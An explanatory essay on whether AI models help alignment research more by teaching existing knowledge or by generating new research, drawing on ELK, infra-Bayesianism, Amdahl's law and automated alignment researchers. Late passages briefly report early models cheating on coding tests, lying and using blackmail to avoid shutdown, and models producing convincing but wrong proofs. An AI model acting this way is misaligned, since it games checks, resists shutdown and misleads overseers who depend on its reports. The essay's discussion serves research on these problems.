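# Whether AI assistants help alignment research more by adding reasoning or by spreading knowledge

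## Two bottlenecks and two uses of AI models

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The term concerns what a system is trying to do, not how capable it is or whether its user means well. Transformer's 2026 article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* notes that an aligned model might be too weak to do what its user asks, and might also help a scammer run a large phishing attack. Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at universities and non-profits, and in a few government institutes. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety, of which alignment is a large part, had the equivalent of only about 600 full-time staff in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Non-technical work had another 500, up from 100.

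AI models can help these researchers by reasoning about unsolved problems or by explaining to one person what another has already worked out. Which is more useful depends on what is slowing the research.

### What holds the research up

A field has a *reasoning bottleneck* when the amount of good thinking that goes into its open problems limits progress. Everyone working on a problem may fully understand it, and still nobody has the idea that would solve it.

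Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem of this kind. An AI system may know things that its developers cannot check, and the problem is how to train it to report honestly what it believes about them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the example of a weather reporter, a model that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. The developers can check an answer about rainfall against the measurements, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot directly reward a true answer about it. Sunshine is "latent", meaning hidden from the people who ask.

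Training a model with feedback on the answers people can judge may not make it honest about everything else, because two different models would do equally well in such training. One reports what it believes, while the other predicts which answer the evaluators would mark as true and gives that. As long as the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both models give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only later, on some question that the evaluators would get wrong. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy that relies on feedback and looks only at behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback in training is correct. This result doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model, or methods that usually work but have no guarantee.

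Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that had posed the problem, ran a contest that deliberately did not require a full solution. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample described so far. A proposal could earn $50,000 if the organisers had not considered it and it either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, so nobody won the top amount. Poor communication does not look like the obstacle here, because dozens of entrants understood the problem well enough to win a prize, and a better explanation of it would not have supplied the missing idea.

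A *transmission bottleneck* occurs when progress is limited by how slowly understanding passes from those who have it to those who could use, extend or check it. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and decide in a world too complicated for it to model exactly. It has had a transmission bottleneck since *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) first presented the theory at length.

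Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses a simple example in which a powerful predictor, Omega, has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of a yes, and chooses which one to put to an opponent. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, describes his uncertainty with a single probability distribution. He calculates that the bet is worth five cents on average, so he accepts. But Omega can foresee his answers and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, which happens three times in four, so Bob loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, keeps a set of distributions covering the ways Omega might choose, and values each action by its worst average result across the set. Betting then has a negative value and refusing has a value of zero, so she refuses.

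The original write-up was much harder to read. Diffractor and Kosoy warned readers that it required "loading a tower of novel concepts" and that nobody could read it in one sitting. Two years later, the alignment researcher Abram Demski reported in *Job Offering* that several people he had talked to had "bounced off" it. Demski thought the theory very promising. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still could not apply the ideas with confidence in his own work. He was advertising for a mathematician to re-explain the theory from the ground up. Diffractor and Kosoy have since added a note saying that they no longer recommend their sequence as an introduction and directing readers to Gelb's instead. Gelb's introduction came about five years after the theory.

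Some of the slow uptake may reflect doubt about whether the theory was worth learning, as well as difficulty with the text. One mathematician replied to Demski that it was hard to tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about.

Some of what experts know is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that they use but have not written down. In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Harry Collins, who studied how scientists pass on skills, describes laboratories that tried to build a new kind of laser, the TEA laser, from published articles. All of them failed. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the upper electrode, while people who had only the circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long for the laser to work. A model that learns from text has no obvious way of getting this kind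 of knowledge.

### Teaching use and reasoning use

*Teaching use* means using an AI model as a tutor, explainer or literature synthesizer (a system that finds papers on a question and writes a cited summary of them) to learn what others already know. *Reasoning use* means using a model to propose ideas, work out arguments or run research to discover something new.

This division differs from one that alignment researchers drew earlier. *Cyborgism*, a February 2023 proposal, contrasted outsourcing research to AI assistants with using tools that let a person closely steer a model's output, for instance by generating a tree of possible continuations and pruning the bad branches. The two approaches differ in who steers, but both are reasoning use when the aim is a new idea.

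A single chat session can include both uses. Suppose a researcher asks a model why each known strategy for ELK fails, follows the explanation, and then asks for a strategy that avoids all the failures. The explanation is teaching use, and the strategy, if it is new, is reasoning use. Teaching use can also help a person with their own reasoning. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recalls in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that a model once or twice pointed him to an existing result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

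So the test has to check, for each result, whether the person learned something already known or something new was found. An example from mathematics shows what happens when people skip this step. Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions, which was useful work and an example of teaching use.

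Applying the test properly takes a surprising amount of labour. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Of the 200 candidate answers that the team could definitely grade, 137 were wrong, and another 50 were correct only on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. The remaining 13 fell into four groups:

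- two new solutions to whole problems
- three new solutions to part of a problem
- three correct solutions that the agent had worked out for itself but that people then found in the literature
- five cases in which the agent reported that a published solution already existed

The three rediscoveries are hard to classify. As far as the team could tell from its logs, the agent reasoned its way to the answers, though it might have absorbed the solutions in training without any sign of the source. Under the test they still count as known, because they added no new result to mathematics. A literature search cut the count of new solutions from nine to five, and Feng and colleagues found that search harder than checking the proofs. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, also lists unclear overlap with earlier work among the problems in judging such announcements. The problem may be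 worse in alignment, since much of its literature consists of forum posts in unsettled vocabulary.

### What the models can do at the end of 2026

AI models are now strong at both uses. Early in the year, Scientific American described them as unrivalled at searching and synthesizing the mathematical literature, however obscure the topic. The reasoning use has advanced faster. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro to get a new solution to a problem that leading mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that by May mathematicians had begun to see original thought in some model outputs, including surprising connections between subfields.

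According to Transformer, a model given a description of an alignment experiment and some supervision can write the code, run the experiment and plot the results. Anthropic reports that its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that devise and test methods largely by themselves, beat 28 experienced people on well-characterised alignment failures. But the researchers Transformer asked knew of no public test for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research on its own.

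### How much faster the whole would go

Making one part of a job much faster can make little difference to how long the whole job takes. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the maximum overall speed-up based on the share of the job that isn't accelerated. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies the law to research, where data agreements, hiring, visas and peer review can each take months or years, and AI shortens almost none of them.

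The overall speed-up is the old total time divided by the new total time, where each part's new time is its old time divided by the factor by which that part gets faster. Suppose that on the way to an alignment result, learning what others know takes 30% of the time, reasoning takes 50%, and judging and conveying the result takes 20%. If teaching use makes learning 3 times faster, the 30% shrinks to 10%, and the whole job takes 80% of its old time, a speed-up of 1.25. If reasoning use makes reasoning 10 times faster, the 50% shrinks to 5%, and the job takes 55% of its old time, a speed-up of 1.82. With both, the job takes 35% of its old time, a speed-up of 2.86. Even if learning and reasoning took no time, judging and conveying the result would still take 20% of the old total, so speeding up only learning and reasoning can't make the whole job more than 5 times faster.

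These shares are invented, and the answer turns on them. The table keeps the same two improvements and changes only the shares.

| Learning / reasoning / judging and conveying | Learning 3× faster | Reasoning 10× faster | Both | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 50% / 20% | 1.25 | 1.82 | 2.86 | 5 |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 1.67 | 1.22 | 2.38 | 5 |
| 20% / 30% / 50% | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.68 | 2 |

When learning takes 60% of the time, teaching use saves more time, even though it makes learning only 3 times faster. Making learning 3 times faster saves two thirds of the learning time, and making reasoning 10 times faster saves nine tenths of the reasoning time, so teaching use saves more only if learning takes more than 1.35 times as long as reasoning. In the bottom row, neither use saves much because half the time goes to work that neither speeds up.

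Each use also makes the other more valuable. In the top row, faster learning alone speeds up research by a factor of 1.25. When reasoning is already 10 times faster, faster learning speeds up research by a further factor of 1.57, because learning then takes up a larger share of the remaining time.

The formula treats each part as a fixed amount of work, which it may not be. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of how fast AI research could go, acknowledges that choosing experiments very well can partly make up for slow coding and slow runs, because fewer experiments are then needed. It still argues that the slowest step can hold back the whole process.

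A larger omission is that Amdahl's law, as used here, covers only the time one researcher or team takes to reach one result. Using AI models to teach can also increase the number of researchers, by helping newcomers who would otherwise have given up on the material. If the number of technical staff grew from 600 to 1,200 this way, output might double without anyone working faster, but only if the newcomers' work adds to what the others are doing.

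## The case for using AI models to teach and explain

The argument for using AI models to teach begins with a calculation about how large a field can get. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) consider a group of N people who all try to follow one another's work. Each person explains their own ideas once, which takes effort a, and has to understand everyone else's, which takes effort b per colleague, so each person's total effort is roughly a + bN. As the group grows, the effort each person spends on understanding increases, while the effort they spend on explaining stays the same.

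Suppose each researcher has 400 hours a year for writing up and reading, spends 40 of them explaining their own work, and needs 3 hours to understand each colleague's output. Each researcher can then follow at most 120 colleagues. If everyone spends 100 hours explaining, and this cuts the reading to 1 hour per colleague, the limit rises to 300. When a field grows past the limit, people stop trying to follow all of it and specialise, which makes it harder for them to build on each other's work. These numbers are invented, and nobody needs to follow every colleague, but an AI model could help by explaining badly written papers to whoever is reading them. This would reduce reading time without asking anything more of the author. With 40 hours of explaining and 1 hour of reading per colleague, the limit would be 360.

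Olah and Carter use *research debt* to mean the explaining that authors leave undone and readers have to make up for. Lizka (2022), in *Distillation and research debt*, gives poor exposition, undigested ideas and bad notation as examples. Often the debt exists because nobody has yet found the abstraction that would make an idea simple, and Olah and Carter think finding it can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They concluded that researchers could not hand this work to people with less expertise. In 2017 that ruled out software too, but it no longer obviously does, now that models produce some original mathematics.

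### More to learn before starting

Even with perfect explanations, newcomers would have more to learn each decade. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, calls this the *burden of knowledge*. Every future researcher is born knowing almost nothing and can only learn so fast. Jones looked for signs of the burden in US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and inventors' age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. Solo inventors also switched fields less often between patents, which Jones reads as a 6% rise in specialization per decade.

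He then counted the patents in the chain of citations behind each patent, to compare those that rest on a lot of earlier work with those that rest on little. Patents with larger chains had bigger teams and more specialized inventors, but the inventors were hardly any older when they started. The average age at a first patent was about 29 in almost every field, from nuclear technology to furniture. Jones argues that careers in different fields have to pay about equally well, so people put in about the same total training whichever they choose, and they learn a narrower part of a field when there is more to know.

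In Jones's model, the effort of training depends on breadth multiplied by depth, so a tutor that made each piece half as hard to learn would let a person cover twice the breadth with the same effort. If alignment works the same way, AI tutors might do more to broaden researchers' knowledge than to let them start younger. A researcher could then follow both learning theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

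The patent evidence is consistent with the theory but does not prove it. Jones could find ages for only a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they were not a random sample. *Against the burden of knowledge* disputes the wider claim that the growing stock of old ideas makes new ones harder to find. Increasing difficulty in turning ideas into working products, or badly designed scientific institutions, could also explain why extra research spending has not brought faster growth.

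Alignment is also younger than most of the fields in the patent records, so it has fewer old results to learn, but new ones are accumulating. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers a single year and sorts about 800 links into some 70 research agendas. Spending an hour on each link would take 20 weeks of full-time reading. The 2024 edition had about 300 links and the 2023 edition about 200, although part of the increase comes from a more thorough search. Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year.

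### Too few people to do the explaining

In April 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *Call For Distillers*, which asked for people to explain other researchers' mathematics as a job. *Distillation* means finding the intuitive story behind a result, inventing fresh examples and showing why the result matters. Wentworth thought many technical researchers were bad or mediocre at it, and that it took even the better ones a lot of time. Explaining the mathematics in one of his own posts delayed it until two months after he had a rough version. He wanted some distillers to work independently from published papers, and others to join a researcher or a small team and write up their thinking. Mark Xu had already done this for the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano.

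A later review attached to the post describes a wave of distillation contests and projects. Some of the output was great, but much of it was mediocre because beginners were writing distillations to learn the material. Contests did not automatically produce the skilled specialists Wentworth had asked for. Olah and Carter had earlier found that plenty of people wanted to do such work, but it offered no career path and did not count as a real research contribution. Neither obstacle applies to a model. But if a model takes over the beginners' share of the writing, they lose a way of learning the material, since the writer of an explanation often learns more from it than any reader does.

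Some people in the field go further and hold that its scarcest input is people who understand the problem. The problem is odd and gives little feedback, so it takes unusual skills and attitudes to even begin to understand it. The field also has trouble judging progress, which makes it hard to know whom to fund. Teaching can't do much about that, but it can help more people understand the problem. Teaching normally takes experts away from working on the problem themselves, but a model can answer a newcomer's questions without using any expert's time.

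Company leaders and policymakers need explanations too. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a safety problem *legible* if these people can see and understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot. Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but may well release one while an illegible problem remains. Solving a legible problem can therefore do harm, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, since leaders will then wait for a solution.

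The weak point is the assumption that leaders will wait. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. The same commenter suggested that legible problems may mostly be the important ones, in which case Dai's advice would draw scarce talent away from them. Still, leaders can hardly act on a problem without understanding it, even if understanding it doesn't guarantee that they will act.

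Dai answered requests for examples with a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which includes the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking proper care over existential risks. Dai doubted that even maximum effort could make all of these problems legible to the relevant people, but saw some hope in making them legible to future AI advisers instead. That depends on models being good at philosophy, because many of the problems are philosophical.

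### What a model does for the learner

A tutor first has to find out what the learner is missing. Suppose a learner reads about Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian who refuses Omega's bet, and concludes that Ingrid should accept because the bet is worth five cents on average. The learner may not have noticed that Omega foresees Ingrid's answers, or may think that Ingrid averages over her set of distributions, when she judges the bet by the worst one.

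The model can tell these misunderstandings apart by asking what value Ingrid would put on a bet that wins a dollar under one distribution in her set and loses a dollar under the other. A learner who answers zero is averaging, while one who answers minus a dollar understands the rule and needs an explanation of Omega instead. The model then explains the missing piece in terms the learner already knows and sets a new case to check whether the explanation worked. A textbook can't adapt like this, because its author has to guess the misunderstandings in advance. Trials of AI tutors can test whether learners come away knowing more.

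A model can explain research by translating it into the vocabulary of the reader's field. An economist who meets infra-Bayesianism may already know its decision rule, because economists study it as maxmin expected utility, a theory of how to choose when one can't settle on a single probability distribution. To make the link, the model has to work out what role a term plays in its original argument, find a concept that plays the same role in the reader's field, and say where the match ends. The match here is limited because the basic economic rule covers a single choice, while much of infra-Bayesianism is about learning over a long series of choices. Without that warning, the economist would think there was nothing more to learn.

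Someone synthesizing literature has to find matching ideas without knowing which field they are in. Alignment researchers who work alone tend to coin their own terms, so a keyword search can miss a post that contains nearly the same idea. A model can restate the question in the terms of several fields, search with each version, and compare the arguments it finds.

Arb Research ran into problems when it used models to filter and sort the links for its review, one simple task at a time. The automated steps systematically missed papers, so people went through the links again by hand. The models also did poorly at redrawing the list of research agendas to fit the papers. Even after this checking, a reader from AE Studio, a company listed in the review, reported that three of the company's papers appeared under invented titles, although the links led to real work. The review also included a critique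 of the company's approach that did not seem to exist. Models have improved since 2025, but newcomers to a field are still the least likely to notice an invented critique.

Finding all the earlier work first may also have drawbacks. Some people find that they lose interest in an idea before they finish reading, or that the reading replaces whatever was unusual in their own view.

### Whether more people would shorten the work

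If the field is short of understanding, then spreading it should let more people share the work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment non-profits, doubts this. He argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people wouldn't get the job done in about a quarter of the time. His impression was that each new researcher with a real vision of the problem follows their own intuition in a new direction. Research partners and operational support can speed such a person up a little, but another visionary starts a new path without shortening the existing ones.

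Soares had earlier given a simplified model of why the number of people might matter so little. Suppose that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years however many people work on them, because every step depends on the one before. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with 4 on the long problems and 36 on the rest, and 4,000 people would take just as long.

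Soares expects problems to take a long time wherever a field lacks the right concepts. Somebody may have to spend years rebuilding the ideas, as Einstein did for general relativity, or a new generation may have to grow up with a half-right theory before anyone sees what is wrong with it. He thinks observing how current models behave is different because many people can do it in parallel. There is a lot of this work, and Arb Research found so many model evaluations in 2025 that it gave them their own section. His argument therefore applies mainly to theoretical alignment research.

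Adding researchers helps a little even if each follows a separate path, because the field needs only one path to succeed. Suppose each path takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely. On average, a single researcher would need 30 years, the quickest of four independent researchers would need 24, and the quickest of nine would need 22. If four researchers combined their progress on one path, they would need only 7.5 years on average.

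The more important reply here is that the same pattern would appear if researchers had trouble passing on their ideas. Olah and Carter note that some people hold a much more developed version of an idea than the one they have made public. A skilled newcomer who sees only the public version can't build on it, and so starts from their own intuition. To outsiders, the two researchers' ideas then appear not to combine, because neither researcher has managed to learn the other's.

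In an account that Arb Research reprints, Abram Demski, who advertised for someone to re-explain infra-Bayesianism, says that for a decade he watched research partners start with a common project and slowly separate over matters of taste. Then he gave a talk and had an excited discussion about it with a colleague, Scott Garrabrant, which changed his own research. In the following weeks he felt that his usual circle had arrived at a shared space after exploring separately. This suggests that different approaches can combine. But Demski had been giving roughly the same talk for a year, so a better explanation doesn't seem to have caused the change. Perhaps each of them had to explore alone for long enough first, which would fit Soares's view.

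Einstein's case is also mixed. He had the physical idea for general relativity but not the mathematics to express it. In 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him to a geometry that already existed, and a model could plausibly do the same for a researcher today. But Einstein still needed about three more years to reach the final equations.

An experiment could help to tell the two explanations apart. Several skilled researchers would study the best available account of a colleague's approach, with a model to answer their questions, and then predict how the colleague would judge some new proposals. Those who predict well have understood the approach. If they then use it and make faster progress together, poor transmission had been keeping them from working on the same approach. If they still return to their own work, Soares is right that different intuitions divide them.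 If the researchers cannot predict the colleague's judgements even after good teaching, the colleague probably knows things that the account leaves out.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) proposes a related experiment with AI agents. Researchers would give increasingly large teams of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, and find the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat or obstruct each other's work. New agents can start with identical weights and contexts and share their logs, so they don't need years of education. If extra agents still stopped adding much while teams were small, slow learning could not be the reason.

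The result might not carry over to people, because copies of one model share their biases, while the researchers Soares describes fail to combine their efforts because they think differently. A well-defined problem is also one he expects people to divide up easily. His argument counts against some uses of AI for reasoning too. If some steps in alignment must be done in order, a thousand AI researchers will finish them no sooner than a few would, unless each one thinks faster or better than a person.

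### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge, such as where to put the TEA laser's capacitor, is the obvious gap in what a model can teach. In alignment, the most valuable tacit knowledge may be *research taste*, the ability to tell in advance which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. A researcher may see that a proposal will fail well before they can say why.

A model could also draw out knowledge that experts haven't written down. Wentworth suggested that would-be distillers interview a researcher about a piece of work and then write it up, and a model could do the same. It might show the expert two research proposals, ask which is better and why, and turn the answer into a rule. Then it could look for a pair of proposals where the expert's choice differs from the one the rule predicts. Each mismatch would reveal something the expert knew but had not said. Wentworth wanted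 distillers to do most of the work of communicating research so that researchers had to do little, and a model could do that for many researchers at once.

People can't tell an interviewer what they have never noticed about their own work. Someone with a working TEA laser might not have thought to mention where the capacitor sat, but a photograph of the apparatus would have shown it. Records of people at work may therefore be more useful than their answers. Alignment research is easier to record than laser building, because most of it is done on computers and leaves behind code, notes and abandoned drafts. Transcripts of meetings between mentors and students would show which ideas an experienced person rejects and what they check first.

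Much of this material is private. Arb Research uses only public information and mostly leaves out the documents that researchers share among themselves, so a model with the same access would not see them either. Experts may also invent their reasons after the fact, and a rule that matches their past choices can fail on a new kind of problem. A useful test would be whether people taught from interviews and transcripts judge new proposals more like the expert than people who have only read the expert's papers. If they do, they have learned the expert's taste, but it might take years of results to show whether that taste is good.

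## The case for using AI models to think up and carry out research

Even a perfect tutor can teach only what somebody already knows, and people may never work out by themselves how to align AI systems much smarter than they are. In 2022 Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a more modest goal than solving that whole problem. He called it a *minimal viable product* (MVP) for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. An alignment MVP is a model that does alignment research as well as the best human experts and that people can trust enough to use for it. It would help to align a more capable model, which would help to align the next one.

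Leike thought the field had far more promising projects than people to pursue them. If a model could do the work, an organisation could turn money into alignment research by buying computing power. He also found it much easier to judge an idea than to come up with one, so a model might be useful even if most of its ideas were poor, because people would only have to pick the best of a hundred, or a million. But the field, as Leike described it, mostly lacked people to carry out ideas, and a model could help with that without having original ideas.

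OpenAI soon adopted the plan. AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike, introduces the company's new Superalignment team, which he led with Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to solve alignment for AI far more capable than people within four years, and planned to start by building a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level. The team later collapsed, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic.

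In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike writes that the automated researcher is "in sight". At the start of 2025, people at Anthropic still wrote most of their research code by hand. A year later, its model, Claude, wrote almost all of it. Claude also ran standard procedures mostly by itself, did most of the transcript reading, and had passed the alignment team's brainstorming interview.

The effect on output seems to have been smaller than this list suggests. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A manager willing to lose 10% must think the tools make the remaining staff at least 1.11 times as productive, or 1.33 times for 25%. A modest gain is consistent with Amdahl's law, since Claude had taken over only part of the job. However, the poll measured opinion, and models have improved since.

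### Too much work for too few people

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that people will probably need an alignment MVP. His argument has four steps:

1. Working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult research.
2. There may be little time for it, because AI systems that do AI research can speed up the development of their successors.
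3. Human researchers are slow and scarce.
4. If AI does the work of making models more capable while people do the safety work, the people will run out of time unless developers hold back.

The argument fails if alignment turns out to be easy or AI progress slow. Carlsmith thinks either is possible but that nobody should count on it. He also wouldn't rely on a long global pause, or on using AI to develop computer emulations of human brains that could then do the research quickly.

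In Nate Soares's simplified model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. The field's roughly 600 technical staff would need at least 20 months to do that much, and would complete 300 person-years in six months. Ten thousand copies of an alignment MVP, each working at human speed, would complete 5,000 person-years in the same six months. Extra copies wouldn't speed up the four problems that Soares supposes would take 25 years each. To finish those in six months, the copies would have to think 50 times as fast as people and never wait for a slow experiment.

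Carlsmith also argues that aiming for an MVP rules nothing out, because building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence by themselves, they could build the MVP first and have its help with the rest. The MVP might also be within reach even if the superintelligence isn't. This shows that people can take the indirect route whenever they could take the direct one, but not that it is safer. A team that builds an MVP has to decide at some point how far to trust the MVP's work, and it could get that wrong. Carlsmith doesn't assume that people would stop checking. They could let the research run and step in when they saw a problem.

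### Research that experiments can check

To make a model good at a task, developers need to be able to tell good attempts from bad ones. Carlsmith therefore divides alignment research by how people evaluate it.

*Empirical research* resembles normal science. One team, for example, trained language models to write insecure code and found that they became misaligned in other ways too. Anyone who doubts the team's explanation can work out what else it predicts and run another experiment. Alignment researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can look at any part of a model, change it and quickly see the result.

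*Conceptual research* has no such test when people need to decide whether to rely on it, so they can only think and argue about it. Examples include the work that set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, attempts to say what an agent is, and attempts to plan an overall strategy for safety. Whether work counts as conceptual research depends on how people can check it, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research because observations and mathematics could test it. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual research, since disagreements in philosophy and politics can last for centuries.

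A related distinction is between *crisp tasks*, which have a clear criterion of success, such as a test score or a proof, and *fuzzy tasks*, which do not. Even an empirical project includes some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a result implies for future models. Anthropic chose a crisp problem for its automated researchers, partly because it considered a benchmark safer to rely on than fallible human judgement.

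Carlsmith's plan is to automate empirical research first and use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. He suggests several experiments:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well, can use the model to reach the same results.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and find people who miss them. Then see whether AI assistance helps these people to spot the mistakes.
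- Train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark. This gives some evidence of how it will do on problems too hard for anyone to mark.

All three methods of checking need some known answers, and the research that people most want help with doesn't have any. A method that works for string theory might fail for a question about what a superintelligence would want. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy, but points out that philosophers often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion. He also expects that building the MVP itself will take little new conceptual research, just as people might build an AI physicist without first making many discoveries in physics.

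Leike reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without getting far, and he doesn't really know why. He argues that much of alignment research can do without them. Researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, and they spend only a very small share of their time on decisions that need research taste. A model that lacks taste could try many things, including unpromising ones, and replicate the most interesting results to check them.

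The share of research time a task takes may be a misleading measure of its importance. Choosing what to study might take an afternoon and determine whether the next six months of experiments are useful. Trying everything avoids the need to choose well only if experiments require few resources and someone can recognise an important result, which also takes judgment.

### Automating procedures and automating research

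In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research argued that researchers should start with whatever current models could already do. He thought a plan to build a very capable AI and then ask it to solve alignment had obvious flaws, because nobody would know whether to trust the AI, the request was too vague, and people who hadn't thought hard about how to judge a plan couldn't tell whether the AI's plan was good.

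Hobbhahn distinguishes two kinds of automation. In *pipeline automation*, people design a procedure and the model carries it out. Someone who wants to test models for deception might first have a model write simple test questions, then build simulated workplaces, and later maintain thousands of these by itself while people decide which dangers to test for. In *research automation*, the model takes over the research process, including the ideas. Hobbhahn expected models to start with well-defined 30-minute projects and mostly useless ideas of their own, then move to four-hour projects with ideas of mixed quality, then to vaguer projects of a day or more, and finally to projects lasting months, with ideas as good as a top researcher's.

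Most of what Leike described in early 2026 was pipeline automation: writing code, running standard tests, reading transcripts and auditing models. Passing a brainstorming interview is weak evidence of research automation, because having a good idea in an interview is much easier than choosing a project that turns out well.

Pipeline automation may still achieve a lot. Hobbhahn thought monitoring, which uses one model to watch another for bad behaviour, could improve greatly with almost no new insights, because there are many small variations to try. In interpretability, a model can already label the features that researchers find inside a network. Replacing the field's whole approach would be much harder, since researchers have struggled for years to agree on how to evaluate a new one.

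Hobbhahn expects researchers to spend their time directing many automated researchers as models take over the execution. He advised them to prepare by writing down well-defined projects and developing measures of success that a model can't easily game. He also wanted methods that reliably make models safer as spending on computing power increases, and sketched an organisation that would use a $2.5 million grant to look for one. About $400,000 would pay for a series of test runs, each costing twice as much as the last, from $6,300 to $200,000. If safety improved predictably along the series, the funder would pay for larger runs. If it didn't, the organisation would close or try something else.

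### A person steering a model's thoughts

*Cyborgism* (2023) proposed that researchers steer a model's output by hand, to get new thinking from it without handing the research over to it. The proposal was for base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Such a model has no goal, loses track of a long argument and can go off in a completely different direction after a small change to the prompt.

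*Cyborgism* treats a model's forgetfulness and variability as strengths when a person supplies the goal and the judgement, though they are faults to someone building an autonomous researcher. A model that doesn't remember yesterday's failed approach can look at the problem afresh, and one that varies wildly will sometimes produce something no careful assistant would. The person can discard the bad continuations, so the quality of the best output matters, not the average. Training a model to be consistent and helpful tends to remove this variety.

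The proposal also had a safety argument against autonomous researchers. A reliable one would need goals, long-term coherence and an accurate understanding of its situation, the same traits that would make an AI dangerous. By the time agents became really useful for alignment, they would be close to posing a threat, which would leave little time to benefit from them.

AI companies built the agents anyway. A model that can run standard research procedures by itself doesn't need a person to choose between its sentences, so the practical reason for working this way is now much weaker. The evidence on the safety argument is mixed. Leike recalls that early models with a lot of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind modern agents, cheated on coding tests, lied and were often willing to use blackmail to avoid being shut down. During 2025, simple changes to training reduced such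 behaviour considerably, at least on Anthropic's automated audits, which he calls very imperfect. But he says this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models do.

In Hobbhahn's fleets, people still do the steering, but they steer projects instead of paragraphs. This lets them direct far more work, but they see much less of the thinking behind it. *Cyborgism* foresaw something similar when it warned that people would be tempted to record how users steered their models and then automate the steering as well.

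### Output that convinces but is wrong

A model could also produce a great deal of research that looks right but is wrong. Abram Demski calls this "slop" in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). When he asked models to solve technical problems from his own work, their proofs seemed plausible until he noticed a step that assumed the conclusion. Claude 3.5 was the first model to fool him for a while, and he took longer still to find the flaws in proofs by the later model o1. He concluded that models were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming correct. An AI company might accept a solution to alignment that looked fine, use it to build a much more powerful system, and discover the mistake too late.

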